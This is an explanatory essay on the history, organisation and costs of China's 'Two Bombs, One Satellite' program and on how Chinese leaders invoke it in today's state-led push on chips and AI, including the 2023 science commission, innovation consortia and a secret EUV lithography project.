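# China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" program as a model for state-driven AI

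## What was "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and how did it succeed?

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" (*liangdan yixing*) is the name for the programs that gave the People's Republic of China its first nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and satellite. Work on them began in the mid-1950s, when China was poor and had little modern industry or science. It tested an atomic bomb in 1964, fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Chinese officials credit this success to the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), their term for concentrating the state's people, money and institutions on one goal. They and many foreign commentators now cite the program when discussing chips and artificial intelligence.

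The Chinese word *dan*, translated as "bomb" in the program's name, also covers missiles. *冷战时代的中国如何造出“两弹一星”* (Yu and Zheng, 2015), a newspaper report of a historian's lecture, explains that the phrase first meant the atomic bomb, the missile and the satellite. The hydrogen bomb was included later, when people began to count the two nuclear weapons together as one *dan*. A defence research plan of November 1961 fits this reading. Its guideline, quoted in *战略必争领域的“非对称”赶超* (Jiao and Sun, 2025), gave priority to the "two bombs", and above all to the missile.

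The government made the full phrase "Two Bombs, One Satellite" famous on 18 September 1999, when it awarded medals to 23 of the program's scientists. Many accounts say it coined the phrase then, but the phrase is at least a few months older. *“两弹一星”精神的形成过程及时代价值* (Wang, 2025) cites a memoir by Zhang Jinfu, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that the *People's Daily* published on 6 May 1999 with the phrase in its title.

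### From the 1955 decision to the satellite

The program grew out of American nuclear threats. In December 1952, with Chinese and American troops fighting in Korea, Dwight Eisenhower warned that the United States might not limit the weapons it used or keep the fighting to the peninsula. According to Jiao and Sun, the United States moved nuclear-armed missiles to Okinawa the following spring. It made more threats during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. Mao Zedong had been interested in the bomb since a 1949 visit to Moscow, when he watched a film of a Soviet atomic test and remarked that China could make a few bombs too. The Soviets turned down his requests for help. In 1954, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told him that a bomb would waste money and that the Soviet nuclear umbrella was enough for the whole socialist camp.

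That autumn, geologists found uranium in Guangxi, in the south. On 14 January 1955, Premier Zhou Enlai questioned the geologist Li Siguang and the nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang about ore, reactors and how a bomb works. The next day, the party leadership decided to build a bomb.

The decision assumed Soviet help, and this time some arrived. In April 1955 Moscow agreed to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, both nominally for peaceful purposes. China's first national science plan, for 1956 to 1967, ranked atomic energy first among its twelve priorities. *举国体制攻坚重大科研任务* (Chen, 2025) shows that the plan used the words "peaceful use" to avoid mentioning the bomb. Yu and Zheng describe the whole program as a product of this plan, but the decision to build the bomb came a year earlier, so the plan is better seen as the means of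 building up the science that the bomb required.

The Soviet Union made its larger commitment on 15 October 1957. Khrushchev had just survived a power struggle in Moscow and wanted Chinese support, so he signed an agreement to help China build a complete nuclear industry and to supply a sample bomb with its technical data. Relations soured within a year over Soviet proposals for a joint fleet and a naval radio station on Chinese soil, and over China's shelling of the island of Jinmen. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it would withhold the bomb and data to avoid disturbing its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. The Chinese later named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of that letter. In July 1960 the Soviet leadership recalled its experts, who had left by the end of August.

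The Soviet experts left during a famine. In the summer of 1961, at a defence industry meeting in Beidaihe, the ministries that produced weapons proposed suspending the nuclear work to concentrate on conventional arms. The defence research bodies replied that research abandoned halfway would be lost. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the program, sided with them, and in August he sent Mao a report arguing that work on the bomb and the missile should continue. Mao and Zhou agreed. Jiao and Sun quote a participant, Li Xuge, who later insisted that the officials in favour of stopping had good reasons. An inspection that autumn concluded, correctly, that China could have a bomb in 1964 if the state secured the basic conditions for the work.

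| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1960 | First flight of a short-range missile copied from a Soviet one |
| 29 June 1964 | First successful flight of a missile developed in China |
| 16 October 1964 | Atomic bomb of 22 kilotons, on a tower at Lop Nur in Xinjiang |
| 27 October 1966 | A Dongfeng-2 missile delivers a live nuclear warhead |
| 17 June 1967 | Hydrogen bomb of 3.3 megatons, dropped from an aircraft |
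| 24 April 1970 | The satellite Dongfanghong-1 reaches orbit |

The satellite had the slowest start. Mao called for one in May 1958, and the Academy of Sciences set up a team, but the project made little progress until late 1964. The space physicist Zhao Jiuzhang then wrote to Zhou that satellites would serve defence directly and that the satellite and long-range missile programs would help each other.

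China had a hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The same step took the Soviet Union four years, the United States a little over seven and France eight and a half, according to Jiang (2025) in *科技举国体制在“两弹一艇”研制中的实践、特点与启示*. The figures for other countries depend on what counts as a first hydrogen bomb, and another Chinese count gives 75 months for the Soviet Union and 103 for the United States. China was fastest by either count. One reason is that theorists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb well before the atomic bomb was ready.

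### How the state divided the work

By the end of 1961, the leadership had created seven groups, ministries and commissions with some authority over nuclear and missile work. Wang points out that coordinating them had become a problem. In 1962 the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, proposed to test a bomb within two years. To make that possible, Mao approved the Central Special Commission, a new body above all the others. Zhou chaired it, and its other members were seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank.

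According to Chen, the commission directed nuclear production, weapons research and testing, checked whether the ministries kept to their plans, and could move people, materials and money between organisations as needed. Its meetings dealt with specific problems and brought in the people who had to solve them. In January 1963, for example, the Second Ministry reported that the uranium mines were falling behind the needs of the rest of the production chain, and in March the commission responded with eight decisions on the mines. The commission could give ministries orders that no single ministry could have given its equals, because the people who ran the economy and the armed forces sat on it.

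However, it was less than two years old when the first bomb went off, and the reactor, the main plants and the weapons institute all predated it. It therefore explains the pace of the final stretch better than the program as a whole. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, adds that mobilisation in Mao's China had to work against a fragmented, decentralised bureaucracy. The acute threat from abroad made mobilisation easier to justify.

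Jiang, a former party official at a state uranium plant, counts 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and colleges that worked on the atomic bomb. The Second Ministry designed and assembled the weapon and ran the nuclear plants. The First Ministry of Machine Building used nearly 300 factories to make equipment for those plants. The metallurgical ministry produced graphite and special tubing for reactors, and the coal ministry lent miners. Tsinghua University developed a chemical process for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The army ran the test site and the research institute that measured the explosions.

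The Academy of Sciences took on more than 300 research tasks across some 30 institutes. Each institute sorted its share by importance. Core tasks went to a special new laboratory, supporting tasks went to existing groups with extra staff and equipment, and long-range theoretical work that involved no secrets stayed where it was.

The leadership also cut back competing projects. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and China had begun building plants for both. After the Soviet withdrawal, the Second Ministry concentrated its resources on uranium and suspended construction of the plutonium plants, though plutonium research continued. The nuclear submarine project was reduced to a small design team until 1965. Work on nuclear power stations and on medical and agricultural uses of isotopes shrank or stopped. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and learned from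 the test debris that China had used uranium.

The state assigned scientists to the program by order. *试论秦元勋教授在“两弹”(原子弹、氢弹)突破中的贡献* (Zhang) records that in January 1960 Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, approved the transfer of 105 senior and mid-level specialists to the weapons program, each with a date and a place to report. When the program needed scientists to prepare the test site that year, Nie told Qian Sanqiang to pick them and said that no organisation could refuse to release the people he named. Qian named six. *“点将配兵”与重大突破* (Jia, Ying and Liu, 2022), which recounts this episode, treats it as a distinct method in which a trusted scientist chooses the leaders and the state then supplies each with staff and equipment. Qian recommended the physicist Zhu Guangya to direct the weapons research, even though Zhu was in his mid-thirties and not eminent, because he had sound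 judgement and got on with both older and younger colleagues.

Some of the people who moved gave up work they loved. According to Wang, the chemist Huang Yaozeng had to drop his research on synthesising an antibiotic and compared losing it to the death of a son. He then led two-thirds of his institute into defence work on lubricants and explosives.

### Enriched uranium from Lanzhou

The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west, shows both what this organisation could do and what it started from. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and a weapon needs around 90 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so the plant had to separate the two by weight.

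Lanzhou enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Workers turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it against a membrane full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster and pass through slightly more often. A molecule with uranium-235 weighs 349 units and one with uranium-238 weighs 352, so each pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most the square root of 352/349, or about 1.0043. Because that gain is less than half a percent, going from natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235 takes roughly 1,700 stages in series even under ideal conditions, and a working plant needs more. Lanzhou's thousands of separating machines came from the Soviet Union.

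China lost its supplies of lubricant and membranes when the Soviet experts left. Uranium hexafluoride attacks ordinary oil, so the machines needed a fluorinated oil that China did not make. Chemists had only brief published reports of foreign methods to work from, and they tried one process after another, with petroleum samples from across the country, until they had an oil that worked. The Soviet side had kept the membrane secret even while helping. It needed millions of holes nanometres wide and had to withstand the corrosive gas. Wu Ziliang, a metallurgist who had studied at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, led the team that produced one, under the code name "vacuum valve".

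Jia and colleagues list others who were appointed to fill gaps, including Wu Zhengkai, who worked on producing the gas in large quantities, and Wang Chengshu, a physicist who left nuclear fusion research in 1961 to work on the theory of diffusion. By 14 January 1964, the plant had enriched enough uranium for a bomb. The device tested that October contained about 15 kilograms of enriched uranium.

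### How far China relied on itself

In the official account, self-reliance is the program's chief lesson, and the Lanzhou membrane is a fair example of it. But Lanzhou illustrates equally well how much was already in place when self-reliance began.

China received core technology from the Soviet Union in the five years before 1960. The reactor that started up in June 1958 was Soviet, and China's first missile was a copy. Jiao and Sun quote Nie, who recalled that Moscow "truly provided" many key technologies for making nuclear weapons and so made real progress possible. They add that the Soviet Union sent equipment and nearly a thousand experts, and that its help contributed to the uranium mines, the fuel-rod factory and the test site. Yet a few pages later they write that China received no core technology from abroad. Cheung, too, holds that the strategic sector had to innovate because it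 could get no foreign technology. These claims are close to the truth for the years after 1960 but wrong for the five years before.

Training mattered as much as equipment. Qian Sanqiang took 39 people to the Soviet Union in late 1955 to learn reactor and accelerator work, and from 1956 more than 130 Chinese scientists worked at the international nuclear institute in Dubna, near Moscow. By Wang's figures, China sent 9,594 students abroad between 1951 and 1964, 8,357 of them to the Soviet Union.

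Moscow never sent the promised sample weapon, and the Soviet adviser at the weapons institute said so little that his hosts called him the mute monk who would not chant his scriptures. Chinese physicists turned to published foreign work for the design. According to Zhang, they learned from it the two basic ways to set off an atomic bomb, which are firing two pieces of uranium together and squeezing a core with explosives, known as implosion. They chose implosion, which was more advanced and used less nuclear material. A committee of the Academy translated dozens of foreign books and several journals on nuclear science. Other countries had also already shown that an atomic bomb could be built, and Liu (2019), in *“两弹一星”工程中的后发优势与劣势分析及启示*, counts this latecomer's advantage among the reasons for the program's success.

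Of the 23 scientists awarded medals for the program in 1999, 19 had studied at a foreign university. Ten of them had been at American universities, including Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, and Deng Jiaxian, who headed the theoretical design of the bomb. Five had studied in Britain, two in Germany, one in France and one in the Soviet Union. The other four included Zhou Guangzhao, who had worked at Dubna in the Soviet Union, and Yu Min, the central figure in the hydrogen bomb, who took his degree at Peking University.

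Many of these scientists came home by choice, among the 1,536 senior intellectuals who returned from Western countries in the republic's first six years. American authorities also contributed to these returns by keeping Qian Xuesen under house arrest for five years before letting him leave in 1955.

The Soviet Union supplied much of the industrial base, Western universities trained most of the scientific leadership, and the Chinese state combined the two and completed the work after outside help ended. Much remained to be done in 1960, when China had no bomb design and an enrichment plant that could not run, but four years later it had a working weapon.

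### What it cost

*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the standard Western history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, puts the cost of the nuclear program up to the first test at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, or $4.1 billion. That is slightly more than China's entire defence budget for 1957 and 1958 combined. The Manhattan Project cost about $3 billion in the same prices. The comparison is rough because it depends on the official exchange rate, and the Chinese figure covers ten years of building an industry. Even so, it gives little support to the claim, common in Chinese accounts, that the bomb was cheap, and China was a far poorer country than the United States. Jiang cites the wartime cost of the Manhattan Project, more than $2 billion, and concludes that China spent far less, but gives no Chinese figure.

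Spending was heaviest during and around the famine of 1959–61, which followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive for instant industrialisation and collective farming. The famine killed an estimated 15 million to about 45 million people. The bomb did not cause the famine, but it drew on the same exhausted economy, and officials who wanted to stop the program in 1961 used this as their argument. Program staff went hungry too. The Hong Kong newspaper editor Louis Cha, better known as the novelist Jin Yong, argued publicly that China should see to its people's livelihood before building nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Chen Yi took the opposite view, saying the country could do without trousers but not without the bomb.

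Construction of the Lop Nur test site began in April 1960 and took four years. Tens of thousands of labourers, some of them prisoners, built it in harsh desert conditions.

The program produced a small number of successful tests and, for many years, few weapons. Cheung notes that production of strategic arms stayed low throughout the Mao period, and he infers that the innovation rarely moved from the laboratory to the factory.

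In 1966, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies in the party and the educated class that spread to the program's scientists. Many had trained abroad, which had made them useful but now exposed them to charges of spying. Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, including Qian Xuesen, and Nie had the army take over the defence research institutes, most of which had stopped functioning by March 1967. Wang credits these steps with sparing defence research the worst, but doesn't mention the people they failed to save. By a widely repeated count, more than 4,000 staff at the weapons base in Qinghai had been persecuted by September 1971, with over 310 permanently disabled, more than 40 suicides and five executions. China's nuclear archives remain largely closed, so the count deserves caution.

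Two of the deaths are well known. In 1968 a Red Guard faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, the program's leading specialist in missile materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, whose letter had revived the satellite project, killed himself the same year, two years before the launch. Both men are on the 1999 medal list.

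## How does Chinese policy use the program today?

Chinese leaders hold up the program's scientists as an example to today's researchers, under the name "Two Bombs, One Satellite spirit". They also cite the program's success as evidence that the state should organise work on key technologies, and this argument has shaped policy. The current form of this state-led approach is the new-type whole-nation system (*xinxing juguo tizhi*), which officials describe as the old approach adapted to an economy with markets and private firms.

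The Chinese phrase puts "new-type" in front of the old system's name, but readers of official English can easily miss the link. *Striving to Build a Country Strong in Science and Technology* (Xi, 2025), the translation of a June 2024 speech by Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, gives the phrase as "the new system for mobilizing resources nationwide".

### The term in official texts

The term "new-type whole-nation system" dates from at least 2011. In the national science and technology plan for 2011–15, the government pledged to establish such a system, suited to a "socialist market economy", and a science ministry notice of 29 January 2012 cites that plan. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) also mentions a seminar on the system that the ministry held in Shanghai in 2011. Some accounts date the term to 2015, when the party's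 Central Committee adopted it at a full meeting, or to 2022, when officials published a definition.

In 2011 the term described only how the state should run 16 "megaprojects", large research efforts under a science plan for 2006–2020. From the start, one megaproject covered processors and basic software such as operating systems, and another covered the machines and processes for making chips. The chipmaking project had modest targets. Chinese firms were to develop manufacturing at 32 to 22 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer generations of chip) and win 10 percent of the home market for chipmaking equipment and 20 percent for materials.

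The leadership seems to have named the new-type system before deciding what it would be. In their 2012 opinions on reforming the science system, the Central Committee and the government gave it a role in the megaprojects, but elsewhere in the document they promised only to "explore" a whole-nation system for a market economy. The table traces the term from 2012 onward. Li and Yu (2023), who study science policy at Fudan University, quote the wording of the plenums and the Party Congress, and Meng and Pan quote the 2021 plan.

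| Date | Official text | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Central Committee plenum | Endorsement at a plenum; Xi linked the system to a second round of megaprojects, up to 2030 |
| October 2019 | Central Committee plenum | A new target: "key core technologies" |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | A commitment to improve the system, within the national economic plan |
| September 2022 | Opinions on core technologies | A definition |
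| October 2022 | 20th Party Congress | A pairing with unified party leadership over science |
| October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | "Extraordinary measures" in six named fields |

The most important change came in 2019, when the focus shifted from a fixed list of megaprojects to "key core technologies", a category that officials can keep extending. The bomb program had concentrated on a handful of weapons. Naughton and colleagues conclude that the current system's objectives have multiplied, and that many of its projects aim to replace imports that a foreign government might cut off.

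Xi chaired the meeting that adopted the September 2022 opinions, but the authorities released only excerpts. These define the system as a way of organising work on core technologies and "bottleneck" areas. The market plays the "decisive" role in allocating resources, while the government makes better use of its powers. A decade earlier, officials had given the market only a "basic" role. According to the excerpts, the new element is a better combination of an active government and an efficient market. This leaves open what happens when the two conflict, for example when a Chinese company would rather buy a better foreign chip than the domestic one the state wants it to use.

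The Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the 2026–30 plan call for decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI is not on the list, although it depends on chips and basic software. In his June 2024 speech, Xi similarly listed chips and basic software as bottlenecks to remove, and AI as one of several new fields in which China should innovate faster. Both texts use much more urgent language about the chips and software that AI runs on than about AI itself.

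### What Xi has said about the program

Xi cited the program as a precedent shortly before he became president, when he met scientists from China's national political advisory body on 4 March 2013. According to an official compilation of his remarks on science and technology (2023), he told them that China's greatest advantage was the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks. He said China had relied on this "magic weapon" for the bombs and the satellite and would rely on it again for future innovation. He added that this approach now had to fit the conditions of a market economy.

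That July, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xi asked researchers to carry forward the spirit of the program and of China's crewed space flights. In December he used the program as a model for information technology, more than four years before the American measures that are usually cited as the reason for the comparison. In a written response on 20 December to a proposal the Chinese Academy of Engineering had sent the leadership, he said that China had to end its dependence on others for key technologies such as operating systems. He wanted a strategy with a timetable, targets chosen after scientific assessment, and concentrated support.

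Those measures came on 16 April 2018, when the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker that depended on American chips, for seven years. Ten days later, Xi visited FiberHome, a state-owned optical communications equipment maker in Wuhan. He said that China had created "Two Bombs, One Satellite" under a foreign blockade by relying on itself and tightening its belt, and that it had succeeded because the socialist system could concentrate resources. He said China should tackle its next technological problems in the same way and "abandon illusions". At a Wuhan chip factory on the same day, he compared chips to the human heart. The compilation's extracts from the two visits do not mention ZTE, but most listeners would have made the connection.

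His account of the program leaves out the Soviet help that came before the blockade. Xi's advice has been less austere than the Wuhan remarks suggest. In the March 2013 speech, he also said that China could not shut itself off from the world and should use foreign as well as domestic science. At FiberHome, he said that growth based mainly on adding resources no longer worked, and that companies had to own their core technologies.

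In a speech on 28 May 2018, later published as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science and High Ground for Innovation* (Xi, 2021), Xi told the country's leading scientists that China could not count on buying core technologies from others. He named advanced chips, basic software and basic algorithms among the weak points. He also said that the market should "truly play a decisive role" in allocating resources for innovation. On 13 July, at a meeting of the party's commission on economic policy, he returned to the program's spirit, this time as a way to motivate researchers.

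The bomb program is only one of his examples. Two days before the FiberHome visit, while at the Three Gorges Dam, he had called it a model of the same ability to concentrate resources. He uses the program as part of a general case for the political system and says little about how the program was organised.

### The April 2025 Politburo session on AI

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders, held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured before Xi spoke. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions the new-type whole-nation system in its first paragraph. Xi said China should make full use of the system's advantages, rely on itself, and direct AI towards practical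 applications.

The summary does not mention the bomb program. Xi may have mentioned it in remarks that the summary omits, but the leadership did not choose to present its AI policy to the public in those terms.

Xi called for concentrated work on advanced chips and basic software, so that China would have AI hardware and software under its own control. This proposal is the closest to the bomb program. He also wanted the state to plan computing infrastructure as a whole. Much of the rest concerned the use of AI. Xi pointed to China's large market, plentiful data and wide range of industries, and called for an innovation system led by companies. He listed ordinary industrial policy tools, including tax, government procurement and intellectual property rules.

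He also emphasized risk, saying that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and called for laws, ethical rules, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, considered the attention to risk the most striking change since 2018, when the language on safety had been vaguer. It also noted that both experts who had briefed the Politburo on AI had spoken publicly about the technology's dangers. But it warned that study sessions usually confirm existing policy, and that only later action would show how serious the leadership was.

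The same analysis found no single technological goal in Xi's remarks and no particular emphasis on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In the 1960s, by contrast, everyone who worked under Zhou Enlai's Central Special Commission knew what would count as success. The April 2025 session gave Chinese officials several aims, and some could conflict, as when a company can deploy AI faster with foreign chips than with Chinese ones.

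### The commission and the consortia

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in March 2023, is the closest current equivalent to Zhou's commission. Naughton and colleagues count it as the fourth such body, starting with Zhou's. China set up the second after Western governments cut off its access to military and high technology in 1989, and the third after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The third, a military group known as 995, still directs advanced weapons projects. In each case, the leadership responded to an outside threat by placing a small, powerful body above the ordinary bureaucracy.

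The new commission took over from several groups under the State Council, China's cabinet. Those groups mainly coordinated the work of others. The commission can make policy and issue documents in its own name, and it answers to the party. It sets national science strategy, decides on major projects, allocates resources to national laboratories, and promotes links between civilian and military research.

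The commission works in near secrecy. Cheung found no official announcement of its first meeting, and the evidence that it had met three times by the start of 2024 comes from a report by Beijing's city science authorities. The name of its head, Ding Xuexiang, became public only in June 2024. Ding is a vice-premier and sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. He began his career at a materials research institute in Shanghai and later spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. Naughton and colleagues had expected Xi to chair the commission. Cheung thinks Xi still has the final say, much as Mao did over Zhou's commission.

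The Ministry of Science and Technology serves as the commission's permanent office and manages the new-type system. This has raised its standing, but the ministry is small for the job. Before the reform it had 364 official posts, or more than 1,000 staff counting its affiliated bodies. It also had to hand over its high-technology zones to the industry ministry. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led jointly by the provincial party secretary and the governor.

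Cheung warns against seeing the new commission as just an updated version of Zhou's. Ding's commission oversees a research system that is far larger, more commercial and more closely tied to other countries, and it has to set priorities across all of Chinese science rather than for a few related projects, as Zhou's did. The new commission's reach is narrower in one respect, because other bodies handle weapons research and much of the work with both civilian and military uses.

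Much of the practical work falls to innovation consortia, groups of companies, universities and institutes that share a technical goal. Cheung counts two dozen at the national level, under the agency that supervises central state-owned companies. State firms lead them, with private companies as members. Their fields include industrial software, machine tools, advanced materials and networks of computing power.

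The details of such a consortium are usually secret, but Naughton and colleagues have pieced together how one works. The government sets a target, most often a finished product, and makes one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation divides up the work and often contracts parts out to smaller specialised firms. Research institutes are rewarded more for meeting technical goals than for academic publications. Unlike in the 1960s, when the state assigned the work, officials also like to publish a technical problem and invite anyone to propose a solution, a practice known as *jiebang guashuai*.

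The market seems to play a small part in one consortium, which develops high-frequency devices made of gallium nitride, a material that suits radar, 5G base stations and other uses where ordinary silicon chips perform poorly. A research centre of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company, leads 21 participants. They comprise four national innovation centres, four institutes belonging to the same company, two universities and 11 businesses, only two of which are private. This is only one case, but here the new-type system looks much like the old one with contracts added.

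The idea has spread widely at the local level. Zhejiang province alone planned 50 consortia for 2023 to 2027, and Cheung estimates that there are thousands across the provinces, most of them loose commercial groupings. Concentration was the old system's main strength, and it is hard to see how thousands of consortia can all have priority.

### The argument among Chinese scholars

Some Chinese scholars share this concern. In a 2021 article in the journal *Management World*, Lu Feng and He Pengyu derive a general theory from Zhou's commission. They argue that the whole-nation system is a special body the leadership creates for an exceptional task, and that it should not become the normal way of running science. Their theory fits the last two years before the first bomb test better than the longer period of building before that. The present system, with its permanent commission and growing list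 of tasks, would have difficulty meeting their standard.

In a 2022 study, Jia Baoyu and colleagues argue for reviving Qian Sanqiang's way of picking scientific leaders, which is nearly the opposite of inviting open proposals. Qian's method worked well in 1960, when China had so few nuclear physicists that he knew most of them well enough to judge them himself. In a field with many thousands of researchers, many of them in private companies, the choice would probably depend more on reputation and connections.

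Other writers stress how much the new system differs from the old one. According to Cheung, Chinese analysts argue that today's core technologies span many industries and need large mixed teams, whereas the state could usually assign an older project, such as nuclear weapons, to a single research organisation. Nuclear weapons are a poor example, because hundreds of organisations worked on the atomic bomb. A stronger contrast is that organisations can now compete for the work. For example, China's Chang'e 4 moon mission accepted research bids from outside the space industry.

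Li and Yu doubt that China's past offers a suitable model for the new system and look to developed countries, where governments organise major missions within market economies. Zhu Changhai, whom Naughton and colleagues cite, uses two foreign cases. One is the American Apollo program, in which the government acted as general contractor and companies bid for parts of the work. The other is Japan's chip program of the 1970s, in which the state brought rival companies together to do research that none of them would have paid for alone. The state was heavily involved in both, but the companies also had their own commercial business, unlike the factories of Mao's China.

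In April 2018, within days of the ban on sales to ZTE, the economist Wu Jinglian, a veteran advocate of market reform, warned that it was dangerous to talk of developing a chip industry "at any cost". By contrast, Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that work on core technologies involves too many fields and organisations for ordinary companies and institutes to coordinate, and that only the government has the authority to do so.

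Li Zhe, of a research academy under the science ministry, takes a position between the two. He would reserve the new-type system for some of the core technologies that the country needs for strategic reasons. He thinks it generally does not suit products that compete in the market or basic research driven by scientists' curiosity. By that standard, the system would suit a chipmaking machine that foreign governments refuse to sell to China much better than it would suit the competition among Chinese companies to build the best AI model.

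## Does China's chip and AI push resemble the program?

China's effort to build advanced chipmaking machines closely resembles the bomb program. Its AI development mostly does not, because private companies pay for most of it and choose its direction, although the state increasingly influences the computing power they use. Foreign observers who make the comparison are usually referring to chips.

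In September 2020 the Taipei Times carried a Bloomberg report that Beijing would give chips the same kind of priority it had once given to building its atomic capability. Bloomberg cited unnamed people who knew about the drafting of the 2021–25 plan. They were describing how high chips would rank, which is a weaker claim than saying China would organise the work as it had in the 1960s. The planned support was for "third-generation" chips, which are made from materials such as gallium nitride and have little to do with the processors that train AI. Officials liked this field because no country dominated it yet.

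The economist Keyu Jin argued in Project Syndicate in February 2022 that American restrictions had backfired, because China was now pursuing technology with an intensity unseen since Mao committed the country to nuclear weapons. The chipmaking megaproject and Xi's 2013 call for concentrated support came before the restrictions, so the restrictions cannot explain why the effort began, but they may well explain its urgency. China started a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad in 2019, the year Washington restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) leaves open whether the restrictions have helped or hurt China on balance.

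Cheung makes the most developed comparison. He argues that Xi has rebuilt a Mao-era model of "strong authoritarian mobilization and innovation" on the assumption that China is permanently losing access to Western technology. In his account, the old model focused on a few fields because China was poor, while the new one aims for strength in many. Civilian research mostly copied foreign technology under the old model, and now also includes a large effort at original work. His evidence includes party documents, the new commission under Ding Xuexiang, and the careers of senior officials. Four of the 24 Politburo members chosen in 2022 had backgrounds in weapons or space. He presents the September 2025 military parade as a demonstration of the model. The parade is good evidence about the weapons industry, which builds for the state, but weaker evidence about chips and AI, which have to find other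 customers.

### The EUV machine in Shenzhen

The closest modern parallel to the bomb program is a secret project to copy the world's most advanced chipmaking machine. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells EUV machines, at about $250 million each. They fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to create a plasma that emits the light, then focus it with mirrors that take months to make. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales to China. According to Ifeng's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026), ASML's records show 314 of the machines running worldwide and none in mainland China.

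In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. The article relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, and neither the government nor Huawei responded to Reuters' questions. The government runs the project as part of the chip strategy that state media say Ding oversees. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress.

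The team includes former ASML engineers, most of them born in China and recently retired. One recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from older machines while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. The team gets parts from second-hand ASML equipment, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the buyer, and from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Huawei staff on chip teams often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week.

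The prototype filled almost an entire factory floor. Attempts to match the size of ASML's machine had failed, so the team made theirs much larger to gain power. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. Its main weakness was its optics. ASML gets its mirrors from the German company Zeiss. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Changchun had produced a substitute, but it still needed a lot of refinement. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

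The chip effort resembles the 1960s program in its secrecy, its division of work among institutes, and its reliance on people who trained abroad. But the state ordered specialists into the bomb program, whereas it offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. A private company also coordinates the chip work, which would have been impossible under Mao.

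Reuters' sources compared the project to the Manhattan Project, not to "Two Bombs, One Satellite". They may have chosen an example that a foreign news agency would recognise. Either way, the comparison isn't evidence that Chinese officials used their own bomb program as a model.

By late 2026, there was still no public evidence that the machine had made a working chip. That October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts, and Levi Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed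 about 250 watts to print chips at a commercial pace.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a commercially viable machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that announcements of progress were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls were pointless. He said China had made an earlier claim about a less advanced lithography machine, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-backed projects were under pressure to show results and attract more money. These are good reasons to distrust publicity, but weaker reasons to doubt the Shenzhen machine, because its builders tried to hide it.

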